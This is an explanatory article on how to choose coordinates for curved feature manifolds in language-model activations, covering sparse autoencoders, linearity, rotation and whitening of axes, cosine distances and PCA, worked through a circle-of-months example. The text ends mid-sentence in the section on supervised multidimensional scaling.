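# Choosing a basis for feature manifolds in neural network activations

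## What a feature manifold is and what choosing a basis for it means

A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of points in a neural network's activation space that represents the values of one continuous concept, such as a date, a temperature or the angle of an edge in an image. The term is used in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Describing a feature manifold requires choosing a system of directions or coordinates for its points, and the data do not determine which one to use. The same curve can be described with one angle, a pair of axes or twenty-odd separate detectors.

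### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. A language model holds one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word) at each layer. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the entries change together, and it need not line up with any single entry.

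A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the linear representation hypothesis ties features to directions. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it, each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the activation is the sum

$$x = \sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength with which the feature is present. The familiar evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis covers only the step from features to activation. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input.

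A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference is low as long as few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

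If activations are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. This is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write its training objective as

$$\min_{W,\,D}\ \lVert x - zD\rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW).$$

The encoder $W$ turns the activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the non-negative code $z$. The rows of the decoder $D$ are the dictionary's atoms, each a direction of length one, and $zD$ is the sum of the atoms weighted by $z$. The squared term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. $R(z)$ is the sparsity penalty, either the sum of the code's entries or a cap on how many can be nonzero, and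 $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for a sparser code. If the atoms' length weren't fixed, training could lower a penalty on the sum by growing the atoms and shrinking the code. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 atoms, most with a limit of 64, 128 or 256 active atoms.

### Manifolds and their two dimensions

This objective doesn't account for concepts that have a shape, and many seem to have one. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B templated sentences such as "They are {age} years old", changed only the value in the slot, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19. They projected the activations onto their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Days of the week lay on a circle and years on a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness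 as the other coordinate.

Such a shape has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on the manifold, which is one for the circle and the helix and two for the colour surface. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold, which is two for the circle and three for an ordinary helix or a bowl. This subspace need not pass through the origin, because an SAE with a bias term (a constant vector added to every reconstruction) can absorb the offset. Most of the trouble with bases comes from the gap between the two dimensions. A straight line has no gap, since one number locates a point on it and one direction contains it. A curve also needs only one number to locate a point, but it takes at least two directions to contain it, and sometimes many more.

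Papers differ on whether a feature's intensity, meaning how strongly it is present, counts as a dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a language model tracks the length of a line of text, does not count it. Since every feature can vary in intensity, an ordinary feature is a ray from the origin, and a one-dimensional manifold is a curve together with all its scaled copies, shrinking towards zero. Bhalla and colleagues do count intensity, so they give a ray dimension one. Dimension counts from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly.

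The days of the week could be represented as one circle or as seven directions that happen to lie in a plane. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, proposes treating them as one circle if the points between the days also mean something, as they would if the network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they shifted activations in small steps from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the day names in the model's output changed smoothly.

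### The additive mixture of manifolds

A real activation carries many concepts at once, so a theory of manifolds also needs a rule for combining them. Bhalla and colleagues keep the sum from the linear representation hypothesis and change what goes into it. Their additive mixture of manifolds is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \quad |S| \ll M.$$

Of the $M$ manifolds, a small set $S$ is active on any one input. The input determines a point $m_i$ on each active manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$, and the map $f_i$ places that point in activation space. The activation is the sum of these mapped points. A sentence about a warm Tuesday would contribute one point from the temperature curve, one from the circle of days, and others for the rest of its content.

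The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, so that its points are the multiples $a\,w_i$ of one fixed direction with $a \ge 0$ (strictly a bounded stretch of the ray, since the definition requires compact sets). Then $f_i(m_i) = a_i w_i$, and the formula becomes $x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i$, the same sum as before. In the general case, each manifold sits in a flat subspace of dimension $k_i$, and superposition occurs when $\sum_i k_i > d$. For example, three thousand circles, at two dimensions each, would need 6,000 dimensions to avoid superposition, but Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096.

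The sum also distinguishes this model from older work on finding curved structure in data. Classical subspace clustering groups data points by assigning each one to a single subspace or manifold. Here every activation belongs to several manifolds at once, so activations cannot be sorted by a single label, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that the older methods cannot be used unchanged.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from largely the same group at the interpretability company Goodfire, adopt the model and divide the description of an activation into two problems, finding which manifolds are active and finding where the activation lies on each of them. They also state the assumption that each manifold has a low embedding dimension. A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee this, because a one-dimensional curve can wind through many directions. They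 expect trained networks to avoid such curves because active manifolds that span many dimensions would overlap and interfere. For example, 64 active manifolds in 4,096 dimensions can avoid overlapping only if they span at most 64 dimensions each on average. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, build the assumption into their model by treating each feature as a random vector that is usually zero and lies in a subspace with its own basis vectors.

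How much of this is true of real networks is an open question. Bhalla and colleagues use the additive mixture as a concrete scenario in which they can define terms and prove results, and they say they are not claiming that networks satisfy it. Fel and colleagues also call it a hypothesised model. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". One of their examples is the geometry of geographical coordinates, which they list as a hierarchical tree, but a tree has branch points and a manifold in the strict sense does not. It is safer to read "manifold" as "a curved, low-dimensional shape that the activations appear to lie on", and most of what follows from the model requires no more than that.

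### Three meanings of "basis"

In linear algebra, a basis is a set of independent directions, as many as there are dimensions, that gives every vector exactly one list of coordinates. Interpretability papers use the word more loosely, for at least three different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) has an example that shows all three. A vision network has to represent the orientation of a curve in an image, and orientations form a circle. It could use one neuron whose activity is the angle, or two neurons for the sine and cosine of the angle. In an actual vision network, researchers found about ten neurons, each responding to curves in its own range of orientations.

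In an idealised version, the manifold is a circle of radius one in a plane, and the point at 90° has coordinates $(0, 1)$ on two perpendicular axes. These axes are independent, so they form a basis in the strict sense, but any rotated pair describes the circle equally well and gives its points different coordinates. Fel and colleagues conclude that the unit worth naming is the plane, not a particular pair of axes in it. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about whole layers. Multiplying a word embedding by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next weights changes all the axes but leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. A layer has what they call a privileged basis only where the architecture treats the axes specially, for instance by applying a function such as ReLU to each coordinate.

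The same point can also be described with ten atoms in the plane, at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on. This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than dimensions, so coordinates are no longer unique. The point at 90° is 0.53 times the atom at 72° plus 0.53 times the atom at 108°, but it is also 0.85 times the atom at 36° plus 0.85 times the atom at 144°. The coefficients sum to 1.05 in the first code and 1.70 in the second, so a sparsity penalty on the sum favours the first, which uses the nearer atoms. Because the code is non-negative, atoms can be added but not subtracted, and two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of the circle. Without a bias term, it takes at least three atoms to reach the whole circle, so an SAE cannot learn just the two axes.

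Curved coordinates describe the point by a single number, its angle of 90°. This is the shortest possible description, and often the natural one for a human reader. But an angle is not a direction in activation space. Adding 10° moves the activation one way at the top of the circle and the opposite way at the bottom, and the average of 350° and 10° is 180°, on the wrong side of the circle. The matrices in the network's next layer act on coordinates along the axes, so anyone who works with the angle also needs the map from angle to activation.

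Anthropic's 2024 notes leave open whether a manifold has a privileged basis of its own, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that is an especially natural way to parametrise it. Every point on the manifold defines a ray, so there are infinitely many candidate features.

### The four choices, and what to want from them

In practice, a manifold can be described in four ways. The first uses smooth coordinates, a handful of directions along which every point on the manifold has a value. These can be principal components, or sines and cosines of increasing frequency. The second uses local features, like the ten curve detectors, which are each active on one stretch of the manifold and inactive elsewhere. SAEs mostly produce descriptions of this kind. The third uses learned blocks, which are groups of dictionary atoms that switch on and off together. Each block spans one subspace, so a single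 block can represent a whole circle. The fourth chooses directions based on what the later layers read out of the activation, and relies less on the statistics of the activations.

Someone choosing among these bases usually wants readable labels, but the labels of local features can be unhelpful even when each one is accurate. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve in a language model along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The SAE that Goodfire used for comparison reconstructed the curve from 23 features. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with the prefix 'morph'" and one about human evolutionary history, but none mentions rhyme.

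Researchers also want a description with few parts. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the burden of interpreting the many small pieces and interactions that a dictionary breaks a network into. A description by one curve reduces this burden, but it takes a lot of researcher time and is straightforward only when the researcher already knows which variable to look for. Dictionaries don't require that knowledge, which is a large part of their appeal.

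Editing one part should also have the effect that the part's label describes. Goodfire tested this on a small model trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls through a valley. The model's activations for different car positions formed a bent string. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it along a straight line between two points on the string, the predicted frames became garbled. Some of these lines crossed the string again partway, and there the car jumped to an unrelated position. This toy system has only one variable, so it proves little about large models, but it shows how an edit can go wrong even when both of its endpoints are right.

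No option is best on all three criteria, and researchers can switch between them. Gurnee and colleagues studied the same quantity in the same model using dictionary features for initial exploration, a flat subspace to intervene on the model, and the curve itself to understand how the network builds and compares its counts.

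## Why the basis decides whether a feature looks linear

Researchers who call a concept "linear" may mean any of three things. The concept may be one-dimensional, so that a single direction represents it and only the distance along that direction varies. It may be linearly readable, so that a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, gives its value. Or it may be mathematically linear, so that concepts combine by adding their vectors and a stronger presence means a longer vector. A curved manifold can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Whether a concept is linearly readable also depends on which quantity one wants to read and which coordinates one uses.

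### One word, three claims

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah corrected his group's definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had combined one-dimensionality with mathematical linearity. His revised definition keeps only mathematical linearity, which has two conditions: composition as addition, and intensity as scaling, meaning that a concept's vector changes length but not direction as the concept gets stronger or weaker. Neither condition limits a concept to one direction.

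A circle of months meets both conditions if its vectors add to those for the rest of the sentence and the whole circle shrinks towards zero as the concept weakens. It still isn't one-dimensional, because no single direction can represent all the months. Olah thinks this matters little, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features. He thinks a failure of addition or scaling would be much more serious, and would reopen questions as basic as how to think about weights. He also considered requiring that a linear function recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left this out because he wasn't sure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition.

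Scaling restricts the shapes a feature manifold can have. Distance from zero represents intensity, so a change in meaning has to be a change in angle. For example, two temperatures can't lie on the same ray from zero, because the farther one would look like a stronger version of the nearer one.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, sort the earlier literature slightly differently, into three senses of linear representation. In the subspace sense, the difference between "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between "queen" and "king". In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a regression from activations to labels) predicts the concept. In the intervention sense, adding one fixed vector changes the concept without changing others. The intervention sense requires more than Olah's addition, because the same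 vector has to work from every starting point.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, according to a count by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that a claim of this kind is testable only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It should also say whether the information is merely present or the model uses it, since a probe can establish only the former. The circles and spirals in their list of counterexamples refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction. They don't refute addition and scaling. (Whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature or two independent features that occur together is a separate matter, with statistical tests of its own.)

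### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose a network represents the months as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one, with January at 0°, February at 30°, and so on to December at 330°. A month at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Representations in real models are less regular, but this example is simple enough to check by hand.

Adding a constant vector cannot move every month on this circle forward by one, so steering with such a vector cannot do calendar arithmetic. The step from January to February is $(-0.13, 0.50)$. Adding the same step to July, at 180°, gives a point at 156°, which is close to June instead of August and about a quarter farther from the origin than the months are. A matrix that rotates the plane by 30° does move every month forward by one, so a later layer could do the arithmetic with its weights.

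"Summer or winter" is easy to read. The weighted sum

$$-0.97\cos\theta + 0.26\sin\theta$$

is positive from April to September and negative from October to March. The cutoff is zero, so the sign stays right when the whole vector shrinks, and the read-out works at any intensity.

The number of the month, from 1 to 12, is harder. The best linear fit is

$$\hat n = 6.5 - \cos\theta - 3.73\sin\theta,$$

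with an $R^2$ (the share of the variance that the fit explains) of about 0.63. The worst errors are at the turn of the year. January gets 5.5, the same as June, and December gets 7.5, the same as July. A weighted sum of the two coordinates rises once and falls once around the circle, at the same pace both ways, while the month number climbs for eleven steps and then drops all at once.

A straight line can't separate the odd months from the even ones. It crosses the circle at most twice, so the months on each side of it form an unbroken run, whereas odd and even months alternate. The best line classifies seven of the twelve correctly. A line can produce only 134 of the 4,096 possible splits of twelve months into a "yes" group and a "no" group.

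A third coordinate, $\cos 6\theta$, changes this. This sixth harmonic goes up and down six times around the circle, so it equals 1 for January, −1 for February, 1 for March and so on. Its sign is therefore positive for odd-numbered months and negative for even-numbered ones. Another option is to use twelve features, each equal to 1 for its own month and 0 for the others. Any numerical function of the month is then a weighted sum of these features. For example, the month number is the January feature plus twice the February feature, and so on.

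| Coordinates | How many | Summer or winter | Month number ($R^2$) | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 2 | linear | 0.63 | not linear |
| Cosine, sine and sixth harmonic | 3 | linear | 0.65 | linear |
| Cosine, sine and position in the year | 3 | linear | 1 | not linear |
| First three harmonics | 6 | linear | 0.88 | not linear |
| All six harmonics | 11 | linear | 1 | linear |
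| One feature per month | 12 | linear | 1 | linear |

The third row turns the circle into one turn of a helix. This makes the month number exactly readable, but December and January are no longer neighbours as other adjacent months are. More generally, weighted sums of $n$ coordinates plus a constant can produce at most $n+1$ independent functions. Twelve months have twelve independent functions, so making every question linear takes at least eleven coordinates. A richer basis makes more questions linear but gives the explanation more parts, so it helps to know which questions matter before choosing a basis.

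Changing what a probe predicts can make a feature look linear, just as changing the coordinates can. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth layer. The players take turns, so that player's stones are black on one move and white on the next, much as months alternate between odd and even.

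A linear probe may fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong function of the concept. A linear probe can also mislead researchers when the representation is curved, as in the character-counting case that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

### Where the extra coordinates come from

If the activations lie in a plane, no change of axes will produce the sixth harmonic, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Producing it takes a nonlinear step, such as the one in a sparse autoencoder's encoder. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\theta - 180°) - 0.9)$ gives 0.1 for July and zero for every other month, since the cosine is only 0.87 even for June and August. Twelve such units give each month its own feature. Whether a month is odd or even is then linear in the autoencoder's code but still not in the activation, so a result about one is little evidence about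 the other. The July unit also depends on intensity: if the month vector shrinks to 80% of its length, the unit stays at zero even for July.

The activations may instead bend out of the plane, so that the network itself stores the extra coordinate and a later weight matrix can read it directly. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that this is why manifolds occupy more dimensions than they seem to need. Layers pass information to each other largely through linear operations, which can read more functions from a curve that passes through more dimensions. For a quantity $z$ between 0 and 1, a simple arc is enough to read $z$ itself. Their construction for reading every polynomial in $z$ up to degree $p$ uses a path through $p+2$ dimensions, or four for quadratics. They offer this explanation as a working hypothesis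 and don't test whether training produces curves for this reason.

The loop of months in a real model does seem to bend. Earlier work had shown months and weekdays in the language model Mistral 7B as rough circles in their first two principal components. Modell and colleagues plotted a third component and found that the loops also curve along it. Olah gives a related warning in his note that the later components may be essential to the geometry, even when the first few look clean and the rest are easy to dismiss as noise.

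The table's rows describe how to build shapes. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, writes each candidate shape as a matrix applied to a short list of functions of the number. The circle's list has a constant, a cosine and a sine. Adding the number itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives a helix. Adding the products of that rescaled number with the cosine and the sine gives what the paper calls a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes steadily. As long as the matrix doesn't collapse any of the functions, the list also determines which functions a linear probe can recover, so a hypothesis about a manifold's shape is also a hypothesis about which features look linear.

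Choosing the list in advance can miss functions that nobody thought of. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data choose them. His Manifold Probe looks for a smooth function of the concept and a weighted sum of the activation that agree as closely as possible. It then looks for a second such pair, whose function must be uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the activations on the functions $f_k$ gives a direction $u_k$ for each, and the estimated manifold is

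$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z).$$

He applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. He held out half of each set for testing. Many functions of the release date and the location could be read linearly, some more accurately than the date or the coordinates themselves. A researcher who probed only for the year as a number would have found one of these functions and missed the others.

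### Rotating the axes

If we turn both axes of the earlier flat circle of months 15° clockwise, the first axis points midway between December and January and the second midway between March and April. The distances and cosines between months stay the same, and the two coordinates together still reconstruct each activation exactly. Exactly the same questions are linearly readable as before.

Turning the axes does change sparsity. On the original axes, January, April, July and October each had one coordinate equal to zero, so the twelve months needed 20 nonzero coordinates. On the turned axes they need 24. The labels also change. The first axis used to run from January to July, with April and October at zero. It now separates October–March from April–September, so "winter against summer" describes it well, and in this small case the less sparse basis has the better label.

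The effect of editing a single coordinate also depends on the axes. On the original axes, setting January's first coordinate to zero deletes the month entirely. On the turned axes, the same edit leaves a vector about a quarter of the original length, pointing midway between March and April. Removing the first coordinate is therefore meaningless unless the axes are specified. Removing the whole plane has the same effect however the axes are rotated within it.

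The functions in Modell's decomposition are fixed only up to a rotation, so he could choose a rotation that made the features easier to name. He used Varimax, a standard method that looks for the rotation in which each feature is close to zero on most inputs. Five date features then roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the 32 location features each corresponded to a single US state. The rotation didn't change the manifold or the information in it, so these results are not evidence that the network itself divides dates into decades or locations into states.

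### Stretching the axes

Stretching does more than rotation because it changes angles. January and March are two months apart, as are April and June, so both pairs have a cosine of 0.5 on the circle. Doubling the second coordinate of every month changes the cosine to 0.28 for January and March and 0.76 for April and June. A linear probe can still read the feature equally well by halving its second weight. However, the stretch affects anything that depends on distance, including principal components, nearest neighbours and the reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder minimises.

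Changing the basis can have a large effect on a dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) compares dictionaries trained with and without whitening on a model's unembedding vectors, which represent the possible output words. Whitening rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. Without it, the features were completely different, and the authors could find no coherent meaning in them. They judged this by eye, from examples of the words that most activate each feature.

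If stretching matters this much, it would help to know which stretch is correct. Park and colleagues show that training does not settle this at the last layer of a language model. The model turns a text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, holds an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and gives the next word the probability

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

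Elhage and colleagues described applying an invertible matrix to word embeddings and then undoing it, and the same method works here. If we multiply every word vector $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every text vector $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, their inner product stays the same, because $(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top A\gamma = \lambda^\top\gamma$. The predictions and training loss don't change, but the cosines between word vectors can change considerably, so the usual cosine is one choice among many.

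Park and colleagues choose by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles in which separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the choice but leaves as many free numbers as there are dimensions. They set these to one, for which they say they have no principle, and get

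$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v.$$

This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the word vectors. In the original coordinates, the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ used to read a concept $W$ generally differs from the direction $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ used to steer it. After whitening, the two directions coincide.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, such as male-to-female, verb-to-past-tense and French-to-Spanish. Each concept's direction was the average difference over word pairs. For every concept except thing-to-part, a pair left out of the average still lined up with the direction much better than random pairs did. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The researchers were surprised that most were also nearly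 orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, though with more errors. For example, frequent-to-infrequent overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In a second model, Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

However, orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques both this paper and a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, repeated the follow-up's plots with categories that should not be orthogonal. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. So did lists of random objects and categories built from an untrained, random unembedding matrix. This happens because whitening pushes the word vectors towards mutual orthogonality, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine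 between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

Some of the large inner products between related concepts may also come from how the concept vectors are constructed, even though they look like better evidence. If the differences "adding" minus "add" and "adds" minus "add" use the same vector for "add", they will overlap even when all the word vectors are random. If the word vectors were orthogonal and of equal length, the cosine between the two differences would be exactly 0.5.

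The steering experiment is more convincing because random orthogonality would not produce its results. The researchers added the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the". As they increased its strength, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Across a set of similar prompts, the vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but hardly changed the odds of the capitalised "King" relative to "king".

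Two later studies bear on this question but don't settle it. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compares concept directions in activation space with random directions in 17 models. In all of them, the concept directions tended to lie away from the few directions in which the word vectors vary most. This fits the formula for $\bar\lambda_W$, which divides by the variance. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds a hierarchical pattern in Gemma 2B both with and without whitening, so at least some geometric results don't depend on the stretch. It also shows that such a pattern can come from word co-occurrence statistics alone.

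The argument also applies only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. Many of the manifolds that researchers describe are in middle layers, where no word vectors multiply the activation directly, so the derivation does not apply. Researchers who report a cosine from a middle layer should state how they centred and scaled the activations, and it is worth checking whether the conclusion holds under a different scaling.

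### When cosine similarity measures distance within a concept

Many descriptions of manifolds nevertheless treat values with a high ordinary cosine as close in meaning. Modell and colleagues work out when this is justified. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days between two dates. They then make two assumptions.

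The first assumption is that each value corresponds to exactly one direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the values also form a closed and bounded set, the manifold must have the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve that does not cross itself, and a circle becomes a loop. This assumption alone does not determine distances, since the curve could bunch some values together and spread others out.

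The second assumption is that for nearby values the cosine depends only on the distance between them:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big) \quad \text{whenever } d(z,z') \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the unit vector for the value $z$, and $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The same $g$ must apply everywhere on the manifold, but we don't need to know its form.

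Under these assumptions, the length of any path along the manifold equals the length of the corresponding path through the concept, times a constant. The proof adds up small steps. For two unit vectors, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$. For two values a small distance $d$ apart, this is $2g(0) - 2g(d^2)$, or approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. A step of length $d$ in the concept is therefore a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in activation space. Cutting a path into ever smaller steps makes the error vanish, which gives

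$$L(\text{path on the manifold}) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\text{path in the concept}).$$

On the circle of months, each one-month step is $\pi/6$, or about 0.52, long. The path along the circle from January to July is six times as long, about 3.14, but the straight line between them is only 2 long. Direct distance therefore understates the gap between far-apart values, which is why the theorem is about paths and the assumption covers only nearby values.

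Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. They took representations of colours and dates from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and representations of the years of the twentieth century from layer 7 of GPT2-small, where a sparse autoencoder had separated them from the rest of the activation. For each pair of values, they plotted the cosine similarity of the representations against the squared distance between the values. They also estimated path lengths along the manifold by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. These lengths should be proportional to the distances between the concept's values.

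Dates passed, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two kinds of distance, and colours passed weakly. Years were in almost perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the path lengths did not match the number of years between them because recent years were too far apart. The researchers then replaced the year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between the two kinds of distance rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

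The logarithm is plausible, but it came after the plain scale had failed, which weakens the test. For any smooth curve, relabeling the values by their position along the curve makes the path lengths match perfectly. The result for years is informative only because the logarithm is a simple function with one constant, chosen for a stated reason. The dates are better evidence because the calendar fixed their scale beforehand.

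These tests also depend on the choice of basis. For the text embeddings, the match appeared only after projecting onto the first few principal components. Modell and colleagues doubt that the remaining components are noise, because those components often have clear structure. They suggest that the model represents similarity in a richer way than a simple colour wheel or calendar does. The tests therefore support the theory for the chosen projection of the embeddings, and another projection might give different distances.

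Stretching can break the second assumption. On the circle with its second coordinate doubled, the angle between January and February grows from 30° to 49° while the angle between March and April shrinks to 16°, so no single function $g$ can give both angles. The path length estimates are also fragile, because one false link between separate parts of the curve creates a shortcut that makes many distances wrong. The researchers say they often have to remove such links by hand.

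Extra coordinates that make more questions readable can also make cosines harder to interpret. With the sixth harmonic added at full strength, adjacent months have a cosine of −0.07 and months two apart have a cosine of 0.75, so January's vector is more similar to March's than to February's. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder version in their character-count manifold, where similarity falls with distance, turns negative and rises again. The theory allows such patterns because it constrains cosines only over distances that are short compared with the ripples. With only twelve months, even adjacent months are too far apart for this constraint to apply.

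## Smooth coordinates for the whole manifold: principal components and Fourier modes

Smooth coordinates are easy to compute when a researcher can name and vary the values of a concept, such as the months or the numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers usually average the activations for each value and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the averages. If the values are evenly spaced around a circle, the coordinates are usually sines and cosines of increasing frequency, called Fourier modes. These describe the whole manifold compactly, but PCA produces similar waves from almost any smooth data, so finding them reveals little about how the network works.

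### Averaging, then PCA

The researcher writes $N$ sentences for each of $n$ values, ideally changing only the value, and records the activation $x_{v,c}$ for value $v$ in sentence $c$, always at the same layer and the same place in the sentence. The average for each value is

$$\mu_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} x_{v,c}.$$

We then subtract the mean of all the averages from each $\mu_v$. PCA on these centred averages gives perpendicular components, ordered by how much the averages vary along them. A value's coordinate on a component is the inner product of its centred average with that component. Centring removes one dimension, so twelve months have at most eleven components.

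PCA on individual activations often misses the concept. It fails to find a feature's subspace when other directions have more variance, as Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. Averaging the activations for each value of the concept helps. If each activation is the sum of a part from the value and a part from the rest of the text, and every value appears in the same set of sentences, then the rest of the text adds the same vector to every average and centring removes it. If the sentences differ between values, some of their content remains as noise, with a variance that shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of sentences averaged per value.

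There is no general rule for how many components to keep. One option is to keep enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%, but a component with little variance may represent a function that the others lack, as the sixth harmonic does by alternating between odd and even months. It is safer to compute the directions from half of the sentences, project the averages from each half onto them, and keep the directions on which the two sets of coordinates nearly match. This removes noise, but it doesn't show which components the network uses.

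Averaging also hides how individual activations are arranged. Suppose each activation lies on a circle of months with the sixth harmonic added, and the rest of the sentence shifts it along the curve by up to 30° in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. Averaging each month's activations keeps 95% of the first harmonic's amplitude and removes the sixth harmonic, so the averages lie on a flat circle although the individual activations do not. More generally, random shifts along the curve weaken high harmonics more than low ones. Researchers should therefore also project individual activations onto the components to see how far they scatter around the averages.

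Another problem with averaging is that the same value can have different representations in different contexts. Tiblias and colleagues found this with dates when they gave language models the birthdays of three people and a cue to complete. When the cue was "The oldest is", the activations at the end of the prompt lay on a circle ordered by date. When the cue was about who was born in summer, they formed clusters by season. An average over both prompts would blend the two arrangements and describe neither.

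### Comparing candidate shapes

Supervised multidimensional scaling, the method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, starts from a hypothesis about the shape. The researcher specifies how far apart any two labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ should be. For a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius one:

$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|.$$

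The method then looks for a matrix $W$ that projects the activations into a few dimensions, usually three, so that the distances between projected points match the specified ones. It minimises

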